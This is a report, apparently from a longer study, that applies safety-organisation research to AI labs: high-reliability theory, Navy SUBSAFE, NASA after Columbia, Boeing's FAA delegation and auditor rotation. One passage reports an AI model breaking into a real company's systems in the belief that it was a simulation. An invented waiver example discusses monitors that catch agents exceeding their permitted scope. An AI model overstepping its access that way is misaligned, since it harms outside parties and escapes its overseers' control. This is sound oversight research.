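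Perrow objects that good habits can't make some designs safe. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, a fault spreads before anyone can understand it. Adding backups can make matters worse, because they complicate the system and encourage people to take risks. Each joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets had a backup rubber seal behind the first. The backup made managers more confident about launching in cold weather, and then both seals failed.

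Leveson and colleagues accept much of Perrow's reasoning about design, but not his classification of whole industries. He ranked nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone technologies, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he ranked lower, has always been dangerous. Engineers can also choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

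This also weakens the Berkeley group's reply to Perrow, because air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers were never as tightly coupled as the group assumed. The practical advice for an AI lab is to loosen the coupling, for example by cutting test environments off from the internet, keeping agents from communicating with each other, and releasing models in stages.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's. He found a series of near misses behind an apparently perfect record. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Their equipment had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack. Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake when it broke into a real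 company's systems, which it took for a simulation.

Sagan also found that military commands with reputations to protect had played down or concealed near misses, so other units couldn't learn from them. Defenders of the theory can answer that the safeguards held every time, and Leveson and colleagues point out that the same incidents can be read as evidence of luck or of strong defences. The concealment is harder to reconcile with the theory, because an organisation can't be preoccupied with failure if its people hide failures. AI companies have similar reasons to hide near misses, since publishing one can delay a launch and embarrass the people who approved the test.

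Leveson's most fundamental objection is that the theory confuses reliability with safety. Something is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its parts worked as specified. When the legs unfolded, their sensors sent a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software registered the signal as a landing and switched off the engines.

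Leveson and colleagues cite the idea that accidents are most likely where two parties control the same process, because each may think the other is taking the necessary action. Anthropic and Irregular were in this position with their misconfigured test environments. Greater care within each team might not have prevented the failure, because the misunderstanding was between them.

Carrier crews partly solved this problem. Sailors were familiar with each other's jobs, and up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening to the same channel, so someone could notice when two units had misunderstood each other. Such misunderstandings are much harder to notice when the teams belong to different companies, or when one has never seen the other's work.

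### Hospital programmes

Hospitals have made the largest attempt to adopt these ideas. Genesis Health System, which runs five American hospitals, counted "serious safety events", in which care fell below the accepted standard and caused a patient more than minor temporary harm. It trained staff to report unusual occurrences, held short safety meetings and appointed safety coaches. Over nine years, its rate of serious safety events fell steadily to zero.

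The study had no comparison group, though, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The health system's own risk specialists decided which reports needed investigation, and the definition depends on what counts as standard care. Doctors received no formal training in reporting and mostly told nurses, who filed reports for them. A drop in reporting by staff would have produced the same apparent improvement.

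Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio reported in 2013 that a similar programme had cut its serious safety events from 1.15 to 0.19 per 10,000 patient-days (adjusted for outpatient work). Deaths also fell, from 1.0% of patients to 0.75%. Deaths are much harder to misclassify than errors, so the fall in deaths is better evidence, but this study also had no comparison group.

Researchers in England compared nine hospitals in the Safer Patients Initiative with nine that weren't in it. Care improved in many ways at both groups, and the researchers detected no additional effect from the initiative. Without a comparison group, a hospital could easily credit its own programme with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere. The study doesn't refute the five principles, because the initiative wasn't based on them.

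Hospitals can count the patients they harm, but an AI company that adopted high-reliability principles might go for years without a serious accident and learn almost nothing about whether the principles worked. It could instead measure how many warnings reach the right person, how long they take to arrive, and how often staff find deliberately planted problems.

### Conditions in an AI lab

The organisations in the original studies had several advantages that made good habits easier to keep. La Porte and a colleague wrote that these organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Leveson and colleagues reply that most risky technologies aren't understood this well, and that when a system is, standard safety engineering can deal with most of the risk.

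| Condition | In the organisations studied | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Staff understood almost all the technical details | Partly. Cyberattacks are familiar, but a new model's behaviour often isn't |
| Stable technology | Air traffic control changed little in 30 years | No. New models can arrive within weeks of each other |
| Frequent practice | 600 to 1,000 cable-engine settings on a busy day | Yes for test runs, but not for launch decisions |
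| Agreement that safety comes first | Mostly, in peacetime | No. Staff, executives and politicians disagree |
| A safe way to stop | Crews could call off a landing | Usually for test runs, less clearly for models in use |

Frequent practice matters both for building skill and for judging safety. Anthropic published four system cards in about eight weeks in the summer of 2026, or about 26 a year at that pace. If each launch had an 11% chance of causing a serious accident, the company would still get through a whole year without one about one time in 20. A clean launch record is therefore little evidence that a company's decisions are safe, compared with a carrier's record over a million cable-engine settings. But labs carry out huge numbers of test runs, so staff could become very good at setting up test environments, responding to alerts and stopping agents.

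The studied organisations also had fewer conflicts between safety and their other goals. A carrier can delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences in peacetime, but in wartime the crew's safety may come second to the mission. An AI company that thinks it is in a race is more like a carrier at war, and the Berkeley group did not observe any carriers at war.

Sailors on a flight deck are in danger themselves, and they see what happens when someone is careless. Many of the worst AI risks are rare or lie in the future, and would mostly harm people outside the company. Developers and evaluators may not agree that the danger is real, which makes it hard to build a shared habit of looking for it. Many AI researchers also come from universities, which value openness, or start-ups, which value speed.

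The theory may no longer fit even its original fields well. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a study of air traffic control, found a gap between the theory and practice.

### Arguments for using it anyway

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in 2018 that when an organisation uses AI for high-risk work, the people and the AI together have to function as a high-reliability organisation. He concluded that developers shouldn't supply AI for such work to organisations that can't meet this standard, and gave police use of face recognition as an example. His argument now also applies to AI labs, because they use their most capable models for their own research and security.

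A good safety culture can also make formal rules work better. If employees don't care about safety, they treat audits and checklists as paperwork, and a company can complete them all and still miss the danger. This is a good argument for changing the culture, but it doesn't show that aircraft carriers are the right model. Carrier crews repeat a known task many times and usually learn within seconds whether they got it right, whereas AI developers make something new each time and may not find out for months.

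Aircraft and computer chip design may offer a closer parallel to AI labs. A serious mistake in a new chip can cost its maker a fortune, so chip companies often employ more engineers to look for faults than to design the chip. Those engineers succeed by finding important faults, and everyone expects them to find many. AI evaluators would have an easier time with developers if labs also treated finding a problem as normal progress.

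Leveson and colleagues modelled a design project of this kind, NASA's plan to return to the Moon. In their simulation, rushing development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because hurried work had to be redone, and made the design much less safe. Emphasising safety early improved both the schedule and the budget. These results come from a model of one space programme, but evaluators could make the same argument to developers, who may care more about avoiding rework than about a remote catastrophe.

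A lab that wants its staff to be ready to stop work also has to plan what they will do afterwards. Developers left idle during a pause may worry about their jobs, press for an early restart or leave for a competitor that hasn't paused. Managers who have no other work to offer them will find it harder to call a pause. OpenAI partly addressed this in August 2026 by giving priority to moving safety and alignment projects onto more secure systems while other work waited.

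Nobody seems to have observed a leading AI lab the way La Porte, Roberts and Rochlin observed aircraft carriers. A researcher could follow one model from its first checkpoint to release, sit with both the evaluators and the developers, and record who noticed each problem, whom they told and who had the final say. The lab would have to give the researcher access, but it would have a precedent because it has already agreed to host outside evaluators.

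## Independent technical authority in submarines, spaceflight and aviation

A submarine's crew cannot see whether a hidden pipe joint will hold at depth, so the US Navy tries to establish this before the submarine sails. It relies on technical authority, an arrangement in which one person or office owns a safety requirement and alone may waive it, independently of the manager responsible for cost and schedule. NASA adopted a version of this after losing its second space shuttle. Boeing employees certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf, so their position is much like that of AI evaluators whose employer built the model they test.

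### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best guess at the cause. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers inspected only 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, because the inspections were not allowed to delay the vessel. They found that 14% were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one gave way and flooded the engine room.

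The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. The programme is deliberately limited to keeping water out of the submarine and making sure the crew can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Three offices share authority over US Navy submarines. The programme manager builds or repairs the submarine and is responsible for its cost, schedule and compliance with the safety rules. The technical authority writes those rules and appoints named experts, called warrant holders, who are personally responsible for decisions in their field. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, and audits everyone's compliance.

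A programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement has to ask the technical authority in writing. When the submarine is ready for sea trials, the manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office present. Any of the three can stop the process until their concern is resolved. Because the submarine can't sail without a certificate, the safety office can object without having to prove that the submarine would sink.

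The Navy accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and test forms that the worker has signed, so even a perfect weld doesn't count without a record. For each submarine, auditors check a sample of this evidence and of the installed equipment. They also visit every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including the Navy's own headquarters, to see whether its procedures are sound.

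NASA (2002), which studied the programme for ideas, found that the safety office reported to the same deputy commander as the managers of submarines already in service, while the technical authority sat in a separate directorate. This suggests that evaluators and developers at an AI lab could share a boss fairly low in the organisation, provided that someone outside that boss's control owned the requirements.

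### What the submarine record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. By the time Sullivan testified in 2003, it had lost only one more, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 in those 40 years, so luck is a very poor explanation for the change. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, has since repeated that no certified submarine has ever been lost.

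It is harder to say how much the division of power contributed. The loss rate had already fallen before SUBSAFE, since the Navy lost only two submarines at sea between the end of the Second World War and the *Thresher*. The programme also brought in better designs, materials and training. The safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, 22 years after the programme began, and no certified submarine had sunk before then either.

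The Navy separated the office because it thought standards were slipping. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had started to treat requirements as goals. A good safety record can therefore weaken a safety programme. Staff now listen each year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, which is meant to remind them why the paperwork matters.

Audits also depend on honest records. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel for Navy submarines for about three decades. The foundry found out in 2017, when a colleague noticed altered test cards, and the metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021. Auditors who look only at forms can't catch this kind of fraud, so an AI company's auditors would need to rerun some tests on the original checkpoint as well as read the evaluators' reports.

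### NASA before and after Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) argued that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA's safety offices were chronically short of staff, and the shuttle programme decided how much of their time to pay for. If the programme had less money, it could pay for less safety work. Safety staff also depended on the programme to fund their jobs, which made it risky to annoy its managers. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the safety office at NASA headquarters, and before each launch he had to give an independent assessment of work that was partly his own.

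NASA had received similar advice before the *Columbia* accident in 2003. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, a presidential commission told it to create a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. In 1990, government auditors found that safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2002, a task force wanted safety staff to hold one of three "keys" to a launch, so that they could stop it. NASA's study of SUBSAFE, which praised the Navy's central technical authority, came out six weeks before the *Columbia* accident.

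Dependence on the programme also limited what safety staff could find out. They could not do their own detailed analysis, so in meetings they had to accept the programme's figures or argue against people who knew more than they did. When engineers asked for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing in orbit, managers refused because nobody had shown that the foam was dangerous, though the engineers needed the pictures to show that it was. Their 40-minute briefing then shrank to a three-minute item at the managers' meeting.

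The shuttle's waivers show what can happen when a programme grants its own exceptions. NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had issued waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%. Many were probably unavoidable, because some parts of a spacecraft can't have a backup. But NASA had left more than 36% of the waivers unreviewed for ten years, so few people probably remembered why the risks had been accepted.

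The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. According to the journalist Graham Warwick, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

NASA's first system of technical authority closely followed the Navy's. From early 2005, its chief engineer appointed individual warrant holders for different technical subjects. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced this with a system that ran through its existing engineering organisations, with parallel authorities for safety and for crew health. The change returned authority to the engineers who did the daily work, but made the system harder to distinguish from ordinary management. Under NASA's rules, programmes may not fund the people who hold this authority.

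The new system was tested that June, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might break off again. Griffin overruled them. Both recorded their objections in writing but chose not to appeal, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin said publicly that he was accepting a risk to the vehicle, and *Discovery* landed safely in July. One safe flight doesn't show that he was right. Unlike the engineers who worried about *Columbia*, though, the two officials got their objections to the person in charge, who had to answer them under his own name.

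In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some senior officials in the office developing NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule held programme and technical authority jobs at the same time. Similar overlaps had worried investigators in 2003, and the GAO told NASA to end the practice. An AI lab that adopts technical authority should therefore expect to check every few years that the authority still exists in practice.

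### Boeing's employees who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, more than 1,000 of these employees, known as unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee later disclosed a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the unit members who responded had perceived possible undue pressure. Perhaps more importantly, 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported such pressure.

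Congress ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and the work the FAA delegates to the company. The FAA published the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, in February 2024. It drew on more than 4,000 pages of documents and over 250 interviews. By then, Boeing had moved the management of ODA unit members into its safety organisation. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first.

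The move had not been fully put into practice. Engineers told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers' behaviour changed or they were moved to other work without having asked to move.

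The panel also found that protecting unit members had made some engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with them, because a heated technical argument might look like interference. As a result, junior engineers lose useful advice and unit members hear less about the aircraft. The panel recommended making clear that unit members can advise and mentor colleagues without compromising their independence. AI evaluators would face the same risk if their company told developers never to influence a test but didn't explain what they could still discuss.

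The regulator also did not always back its own representatives. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. A government agency could likewise fail to back an AI evaluator who can report to it directly.

The panel relied mostly on interviews, so it couldn't measure how often unit members gave in to pressure. It asked Boeing for measurements of whether the company's reforms were working, but Boeing supplied none. Executives had little financial reason to ask for such measurements, since product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

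In September 2024, the FAA said in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking each one. In 2025, it renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years. That September, it proposed fining the company about $3.1 million for violations in late 2023 and early 2024. In one of them, according to the FAA, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the member had found that it didn't meet the standards. This happened after Boeing had changed the reporting lines. Later that month, the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates that individual aircraft need to fly. It had taken that power away after the MAX crashes and later problems with the 787.

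Members of Boeing's unit apply government requirements, and their signatures have legal force. An in-house AI evaluator has neither advantage. If the Boeing staff still feel pressure through their pay and their next assignment, the evaluator probably feels more.

### The parts that make authority work

The three cases differ most in who controls the technical requirements, who pays the people who check compliance, and whether those people can do their own analysis.

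| Working part | SUBSAFE | NASA before *Columbia* | Boeing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the requirement | Technical authority | Shuttle programme, in practice | FAA |
| Exceptions | Written request to the technical authority | 3,233 waivers, many unreviewed for years | Agreements between FAA managers and Boeing sometimes bypassed unit members |
| Funding | Largely shielded from programme budgets | Programmes bought safety staff's time | Boeing pays unit members |
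| Careers | New engineering career paths from 1998 | Safety work had lost prestige | Pay and promotion could suffer after an unwelcome decision |
| Technical skill | Named experts in each subject | Little capacity for independent analysis | Adequate, but experienced staff were leaving |

These parts depend on each other. An expert who owns a requirement but relies on the programme for money will find it hard to refuse a waiver, and a well-funded office without experts has to take the developers' word for most things. Career prospects matter too, because good engineers won't stay in safety work if it stops them from being promoted. Even the Navy struggles to keep enough engineers. Sullivan told Congress that it had hired more than 1,000 since 1998 for a net gain of only about 300, and that he was worried about having enough people to oversee submarine work properly.

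At an AI company, a career ladder for evaluators would let them reach the same pay and rank as leading model developers without leaving evaluation. Separate funding would stop the development team from cutting the evaluators' computing power after a dispute. The company could introduce both now, because neither requires agreement on what makes a model safe.

### A waiver request in an AI lab

Ownership of requirements is harder to copy. In an invented example, a lab requires a live monitor for any agent that runs with internet access, and the monitor must catch at least 99 of 100 planted attempts by the agent to go beyond its permitted scope. A development team wants to run 50,000 tasks over a weekend, but the monitor catches only 96 of the attempts because it misreads the output of a new tool. Fixing it would take a week.

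The team leader submits a written request, stating the requirement, the checkpoint, the test environment and why the run can't wait. The technical authority, who doesn't report to anyone responsible for the release, asks an evaluator to repeat the monitor test. The authority then estimates the risk. If the previous model exceeded its scope once in 10,000 tasks, the weekend's run should produce about five attempts. A monitor that misses 4% of attempts would have about an 18% chance of missing at least one of the five, compared with 5% for a monitor that misses 1%.

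She could refuse, or she could approve a run of 10,000 tasks. That should produce about one attempt, which the faulty monitor would have a 4% chance of missing. The smaller run is therefore about as safe as the full one would have been with a working monitor. Her waiver covers only this checkpoint and expires on Monday morning. A safety assurance officer confirms that the 10,000-task limit is in place before the run starts, and can hold the run if it isn't.

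The research executive may decide that 10,000 tasks aren't worth the trouble, but he can't raise the limit. If he thinks the authority is being unreasonable, he can appeal to the chief executive. The chief executive can overrule her, as Griffin openly overruled his two officials, but must do so in writing and send a copy to the board. The waiver then goes into a register, and auditors report to the board how many waivers are open and how old they are. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, the company's leadership can accept the remaining risk itself.

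The procedure is sensible, but several of its numbers are much less reliable than they look. The rate of one attempt in 10,000 comes from an earlier model. If the new one goes beyond its scope ten times as often, the chance of missing something in the smaller run rises from 4% to about 33%. The monitor test is also too small to provide strong evidence, since a monitor that catches only 96% of attempts would still pass the 99-in-100 requirement about 9% of the time. People also planted those attempts, so the test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone had thought of.

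The requirement itself is the weakest part, because nobody can derive 99 in 100 the way engineers can calculate the pressure on a pipe joint at a given depth and test whether the joint will take it. A team leader could reasonably ask why it shouldn't be 95, and the authority could offer little except her judgement. She might then face repeated requests to change the requirement rather than waive it, which would have the same effect but leave no waiver on the register.

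Defenders of the idea can point out that the Navy's requirements weren't settled at first either. It changed the SUBSAFE criteria 37 times in 11 years before turning them into a manual in 1974. A lab could likewise let its technical authority revise a requirement, as long as the authority recorded the reason and didn't make the change to clear a run already awaiting approval. The comparison is limited because the Navy was revising rules about steel, pipes and valves for sea conditions that didn't change, while a lab's models may change several times before it has learned whether its last revision worked.

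The Navy's narrow scope is easier to copy. A lab could start with containment requirements that specify which networks an agent can reach, which passwords it can use, and who must be watching. Security engineers already know how to write and check such requirements, and a breach is usually clear once someone looks. Broader questions, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers, would stay with evaluators and executives until someone can state a requirement that a model could clearly fail. This would leave some of the worst dangers outside the technical authority's control, but clear containment rules might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

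Speed would still be a problem. A waiver tied to one checkpoint lapses when the developers produce the next, so a busy lab could need dozens of decisions a week. The Navy lets shipyards approve small, routine departures within written limits. A lab could do the same, though it would have to watch for teams that split one large exception into many small ones.

The authority would also have to understand the systems well enough to tell a good request from one that is only argued confidently. Few people outside the development teams understand them that well, so the lab would probably have to appoint a developer. She would then rule on requests from former colleagues, and if she hoped to return to building models, one of them might be her next manager.

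## Rotating roles and cross-team assignments

A developer who spends a year or two in evaluation and then returns to building models brings knowledge that few permanent evaluators have. But she may have to report a serious problem to people she hopes to work for. Other industries have moved staff between doing the work and checking it for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The findings are discouraging for temporary checkers who expect the people they check to give them their next job, but more favourable for other ways of moving staff.

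### Four ways to move people

In a rotation, someone moves between evaluation and development for a fixed term, with a job to return to or move on to afterwards. A developer might spend 18 months testing models for hacking skills and then go back to training them. She knows which settings get the best performance from a model, so she should uncover more of its skills. But she may soften her reports because everyone involved knows she will return to development.

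In a cross-team assignment, a developer keeps her own post and manager but spends some of her time working with the evaluators, perhaps for three weeks before a launch. This quickly brings knowledge of a particular model into a test. However, she has little time to learn evaluation, and her usual manager still writes her appraisal while she helps test that manager's model.

An evaluator can also sit with the developers while reporting to the head of evaluation. She hears about a change to the training code when the developers argue about it over lunch, but none of them decides her pay. Rochlin and colleagues noticed a similar arrangement on aircraft carriers, where a man might work in aircraft maintenance but belong to a squadron, which evaluated him.

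A company can rotate its evaluators among the development teams they assess. An evaluator who has tested one team's models for three years may no longer question a weak test that everyone has got used to. A replacement might question it, but would need weeks to learn how the team works.

| Practice | Likely effect on finding | Likely effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation between development and evaluation | Better, after a slow start | Worse if developers control the next post |
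| Cross-team assignment | Better for one model | Worse if the borrowed developer writes up the results |
| Sitting with developers, reporting elsewhere | Better | Mostly protected, though friendships may soften it |
| Rotating evaluators among teams | Worse at first, then fresh questions | Better, because ties stay weak |

### Turnover on aircraft carriers

The most favourable account of constant rotation comes from a study of US Navy aircraft carriers by Rochlin and colleagues. They found that a carrier replaced almost its whole crew about every 40 months, and about half of its officers every year. Replacements arrived even during deployments, because the Navy didn't match people's tours of duty to the ships' schedules. A junior officer told the researchers that it was time to move on as soon as you had learned 90% of your job.

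The researchers saw turnover do some of the expected damage. Crews often lost an improvement before it became routine, and an officer with a gift for a particular task might never do it at sea again. Yet they thought turnover contributed a great deal to the Navy's effectiveness. Somebody was always new, so the crew never stopped training. A typical lieutenant commander was learning his current job, teaching his juniors theirs and preparing for the one he expected to hold next. Young officers challenged the usual way of doing things, and older sailors had to defend it. People also took lessons with them to other ships, often as "sea stories".

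This worked largely because of the chief petty officers, senior enlisted sailors who had often spent many years in one specialty. They moved too, but among similar ships, so officers new to a job could learn it from them. An evaluation team made up entirely of people on 18-month terms would have no long-serving members to teach newcomers.

Aircraft carriers are better evidence about how rotation affects learning than about how it affects candour, because their officers mostly moved from one operating job to another and didn't spend a term judging the work of a future boss. The researchers also chose carriers for their good record, so the crews may have succeeded despite the turnover. The researchers' other cases, air traffic control and the electricity grid, relied on long training and stable teams.

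Submarine crews learn about each other's work without changing jobs. A new US submariner, whether a cook or a sonar operator, has to learn the boat's main systems and how to fight fires and flooding before earning the dolphins badge of a qualified crew member. In a 1995 study of nuclear submarines as high-reliability organisations, Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender attributed much of the submarines' reliability to the culture created by this sort of training.

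An AI company could copy this cross-training with little effort by having every new developer run one evaluation from start to finish and every new evaluator help with a small training run. Neither would have a new manager to please, so the training should help them find problems with little risk of making them less willing to report them.

### Internal auditors on their way into management

Company audit departments are a closer match for AI evaluation teams. Internal auditors check their own employer's accounts and controls, and many companies use the department to train future managers. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites a finding by the Institute of Internal Auditors that most Fortune 500 companies systematically move auditors into operational management.

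Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. They then tested what they had heard against company data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality than others. Three things could reduce the harm: keeping the same leaders or supervisors in internal audit, close oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction from management. Management oversight would be a doubtful safeguard in an AI company, where those managers might want the model launched.

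Companies choose whether to rotate their auditors, so some of the difference may have causes other than rotation. The comparison also doesn't show whether rotating auditors miss more problems because they have less experience, or see the same problems but say less about them.

Several experiments have looked at the second possibility. Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, gave 74 internal auditors a case in which managers wanted to record revenue aggressively, which generally means counting sales earlier than a cautious accountant would. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with the managers. Giving the board more control over those promotions made the auditors even less objective, which suggests that reporting to the board may not solve the problem. The auditors may have thought that directors, too, would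 want to promote someone who got on well with management.

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of reporting lines by giving 79 experienced internal auditors a case about a large investment that management favoured and the audit committee didn't. When internal audit was a route into management, auditors who reported to management gave risk assessments closer to what management wanted. Otherwise, the assessments were much the same whichever side the auditors reported to.

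As expected, auditors on the route into management recommended the investment more strongly. But auditors also recommended it more strongly when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management, which the researchers had not expected. A separate reporting line probably helps, but a company can't rely on it to cancel the effect of a promised promotion.

In *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, Eller (2014) asked internal auditors how likely they would be to report a hypothetical fraud to a superior. The fraud was worth either 1% or 30% of the company's net income. Auditors said they were less likely to report it when the company was grooming them for management. The size of the fraud did not affect how likely they said they were to report it.

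Participants strongly believed the auditor had a duty to report in every version of the case, so they hadn't convinced themselves that silence was right. Eller takes this as a sign that career incentives explain the result better than self-deception does. But participants didn't rate the personal cost of reporting a large fraud as higher when a promotion was at stake, as they should have if they were consciously weighing their careers.

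When a promotion was at stake, they treated a large fraud as less urgent than they otherwise would, and about as urgent as a small one. This may be the most useful warning for an AI company, because a developer temporarily assigned to evaluation probably won't hide a dangerous result, but she may save it for next week's report when she should tell the head of safety that night.

### The case for borrowing staff

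Rotation can also make managers more likely to use auditors' recommendations. *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 355 heads of internal audit, who thought senior managers were more likely to use recommendations from auditors who were due to move into management. Experiments with 147 executives and 47 online workers confirmed this. The main reason was that managers thought these auditors had more natural ability.

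A research executive at an AI company might similarly take a warning more seriously from a respected developer than from a career evaluator. This would make action more likely, even if it reflects the company's lower regard for its evaluators. But managers might also accept the developer's advice easily because she has already softened it.

People who run audit departments with borrowed staff tend to like the arrangement. Hendrix, Wai and Sioe's *Non-auditors in the internal audit function* reports on 19 interviews in 17 organisations that used people without audit training. The interviewees consistently said that these people improved audits because they knew the business and made recommendations that managers found useful.

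Those organisations had all chosen to borrow staff, so their audit departments were unlikely to call it a mistake. There may also be a real difference, as Hendrix and colleagues point out that most earlier research was about financial reporting, while their interviews dealt with operational audits, which look at how a business runs. AI evaluation is probably more like an operational audit. Someone who has never trained a model can easily miss what is odd about its behaviour, whereas financial auditors can check the books against detailed accounting rules.

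Hendrix and colleagues distinguish between guest auditors, who join for one or more audits and have their careers elsewhere, and rotational auditors, who join for one to five years and intend to leave. In some departments, these temporary auditors only do interviews and tests, while permanent auditors decide what the audit will cover, deal with senior people, write the report and check that managers have fixed the problems. This division uses the temporary auditors' knowledge where it helps most and keeps them away from tasks where a future job might influence them.

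### Bank examiners who take turns

Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks, with inspections usually 12 or 18 months apart. Congress introduced the arrangement so that banks would not have to undergo both inspections in the same year.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the rotation of bank examiners as a natural experiment. A timetable determines which examiners come next, regardless of the bank's condition, so if one set is consistently harsher towards the same banks, the difference must come from the examiners.

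Federal and state examiners apply the same rules and rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In data from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management quality, probably the part of the rating that depends most on an examiner's judgement.

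Agarwal and colleagues argue that the arrangement can't be defended by comparing it to a nurse who does the routine checks and a doctor who does the thorough ones, because a nurse wouldn't reverse the doctor's diagnosis. They also found that state examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was doing badly, which was when banks needed the most attention. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures.

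State examiners seem to have been softer partly because they worried about local unemployment and had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them, which contrasts with the audit experiments. Even if an AI company removed every career incentive, a poorly staffed evaluation team that sympathised with the developers could still be too lenient.

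State regulators disputed some of the data. They also complained, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve System, which has its own examiners. Their concern about that interest was reasonable, but the fixed timetable makes the main finding hard to dismiss. A more important limit is that the programme covers only banks in fairly good condition, since a bank rated 3 or worse leaves it.

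Alternating bank examinations between federal and state regulators didn't cancel out the difference between them. Supervision became more lenient than when both oversaw each bank at the same time. Some banks also appear to have improved their figures shortly before a federal examiner was due. If an AI lab alternated between a strict evaluator and an easygoing one, developers would soon know whose turn it was and might schedule a difficult release for the easygoing evaluator's turn.

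The lab would learn more by occasionally having both evaluators assess the same model and comparing their reports. It would then need someone to settle their disagreements quickly. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation into Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank that failed in 2008. Investigators blamed the failure largely on inconsistent oversight by the bank's two regulators, which delayed corrective action.

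### Auditors who change clients

Accounting firms have argued about rotating auditors for years. Some investor advocates and regulators think an auditor who has kept a client for more than a few years will accept questionable decisions to protect its fees. US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over the role after five years, but the firm can keep the client.

But changing auditors can also do harm. A study in *The Accounting Review*, publicised by the University of Illinois (2015), found that sceptical auditors normally do better audits, but that this benefit disappears or even reverses when auditors rotate. Thomson Reuters adds that mandatory rotation improved audits when the auditor believed the client was honest. This may be because trusting auditors grow too comfortable if they stay with a client, while suspicious ones gradually learn where to look and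 have to start again with each new client.

AI companies want sceptical evaluators, so this counts against moving them between development teams on a fixed timetable. The head of evaluation could instead leave each evaluator with the same development team and occasionally have a colleague from another team repeat part of the evaluator's work. The colleague might notice what the evaluator has stopped questioning, and the company would keep the evaluator's knowledge of where her assigned team's models tend to go wrong.

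### How much candour a company can afford to lose

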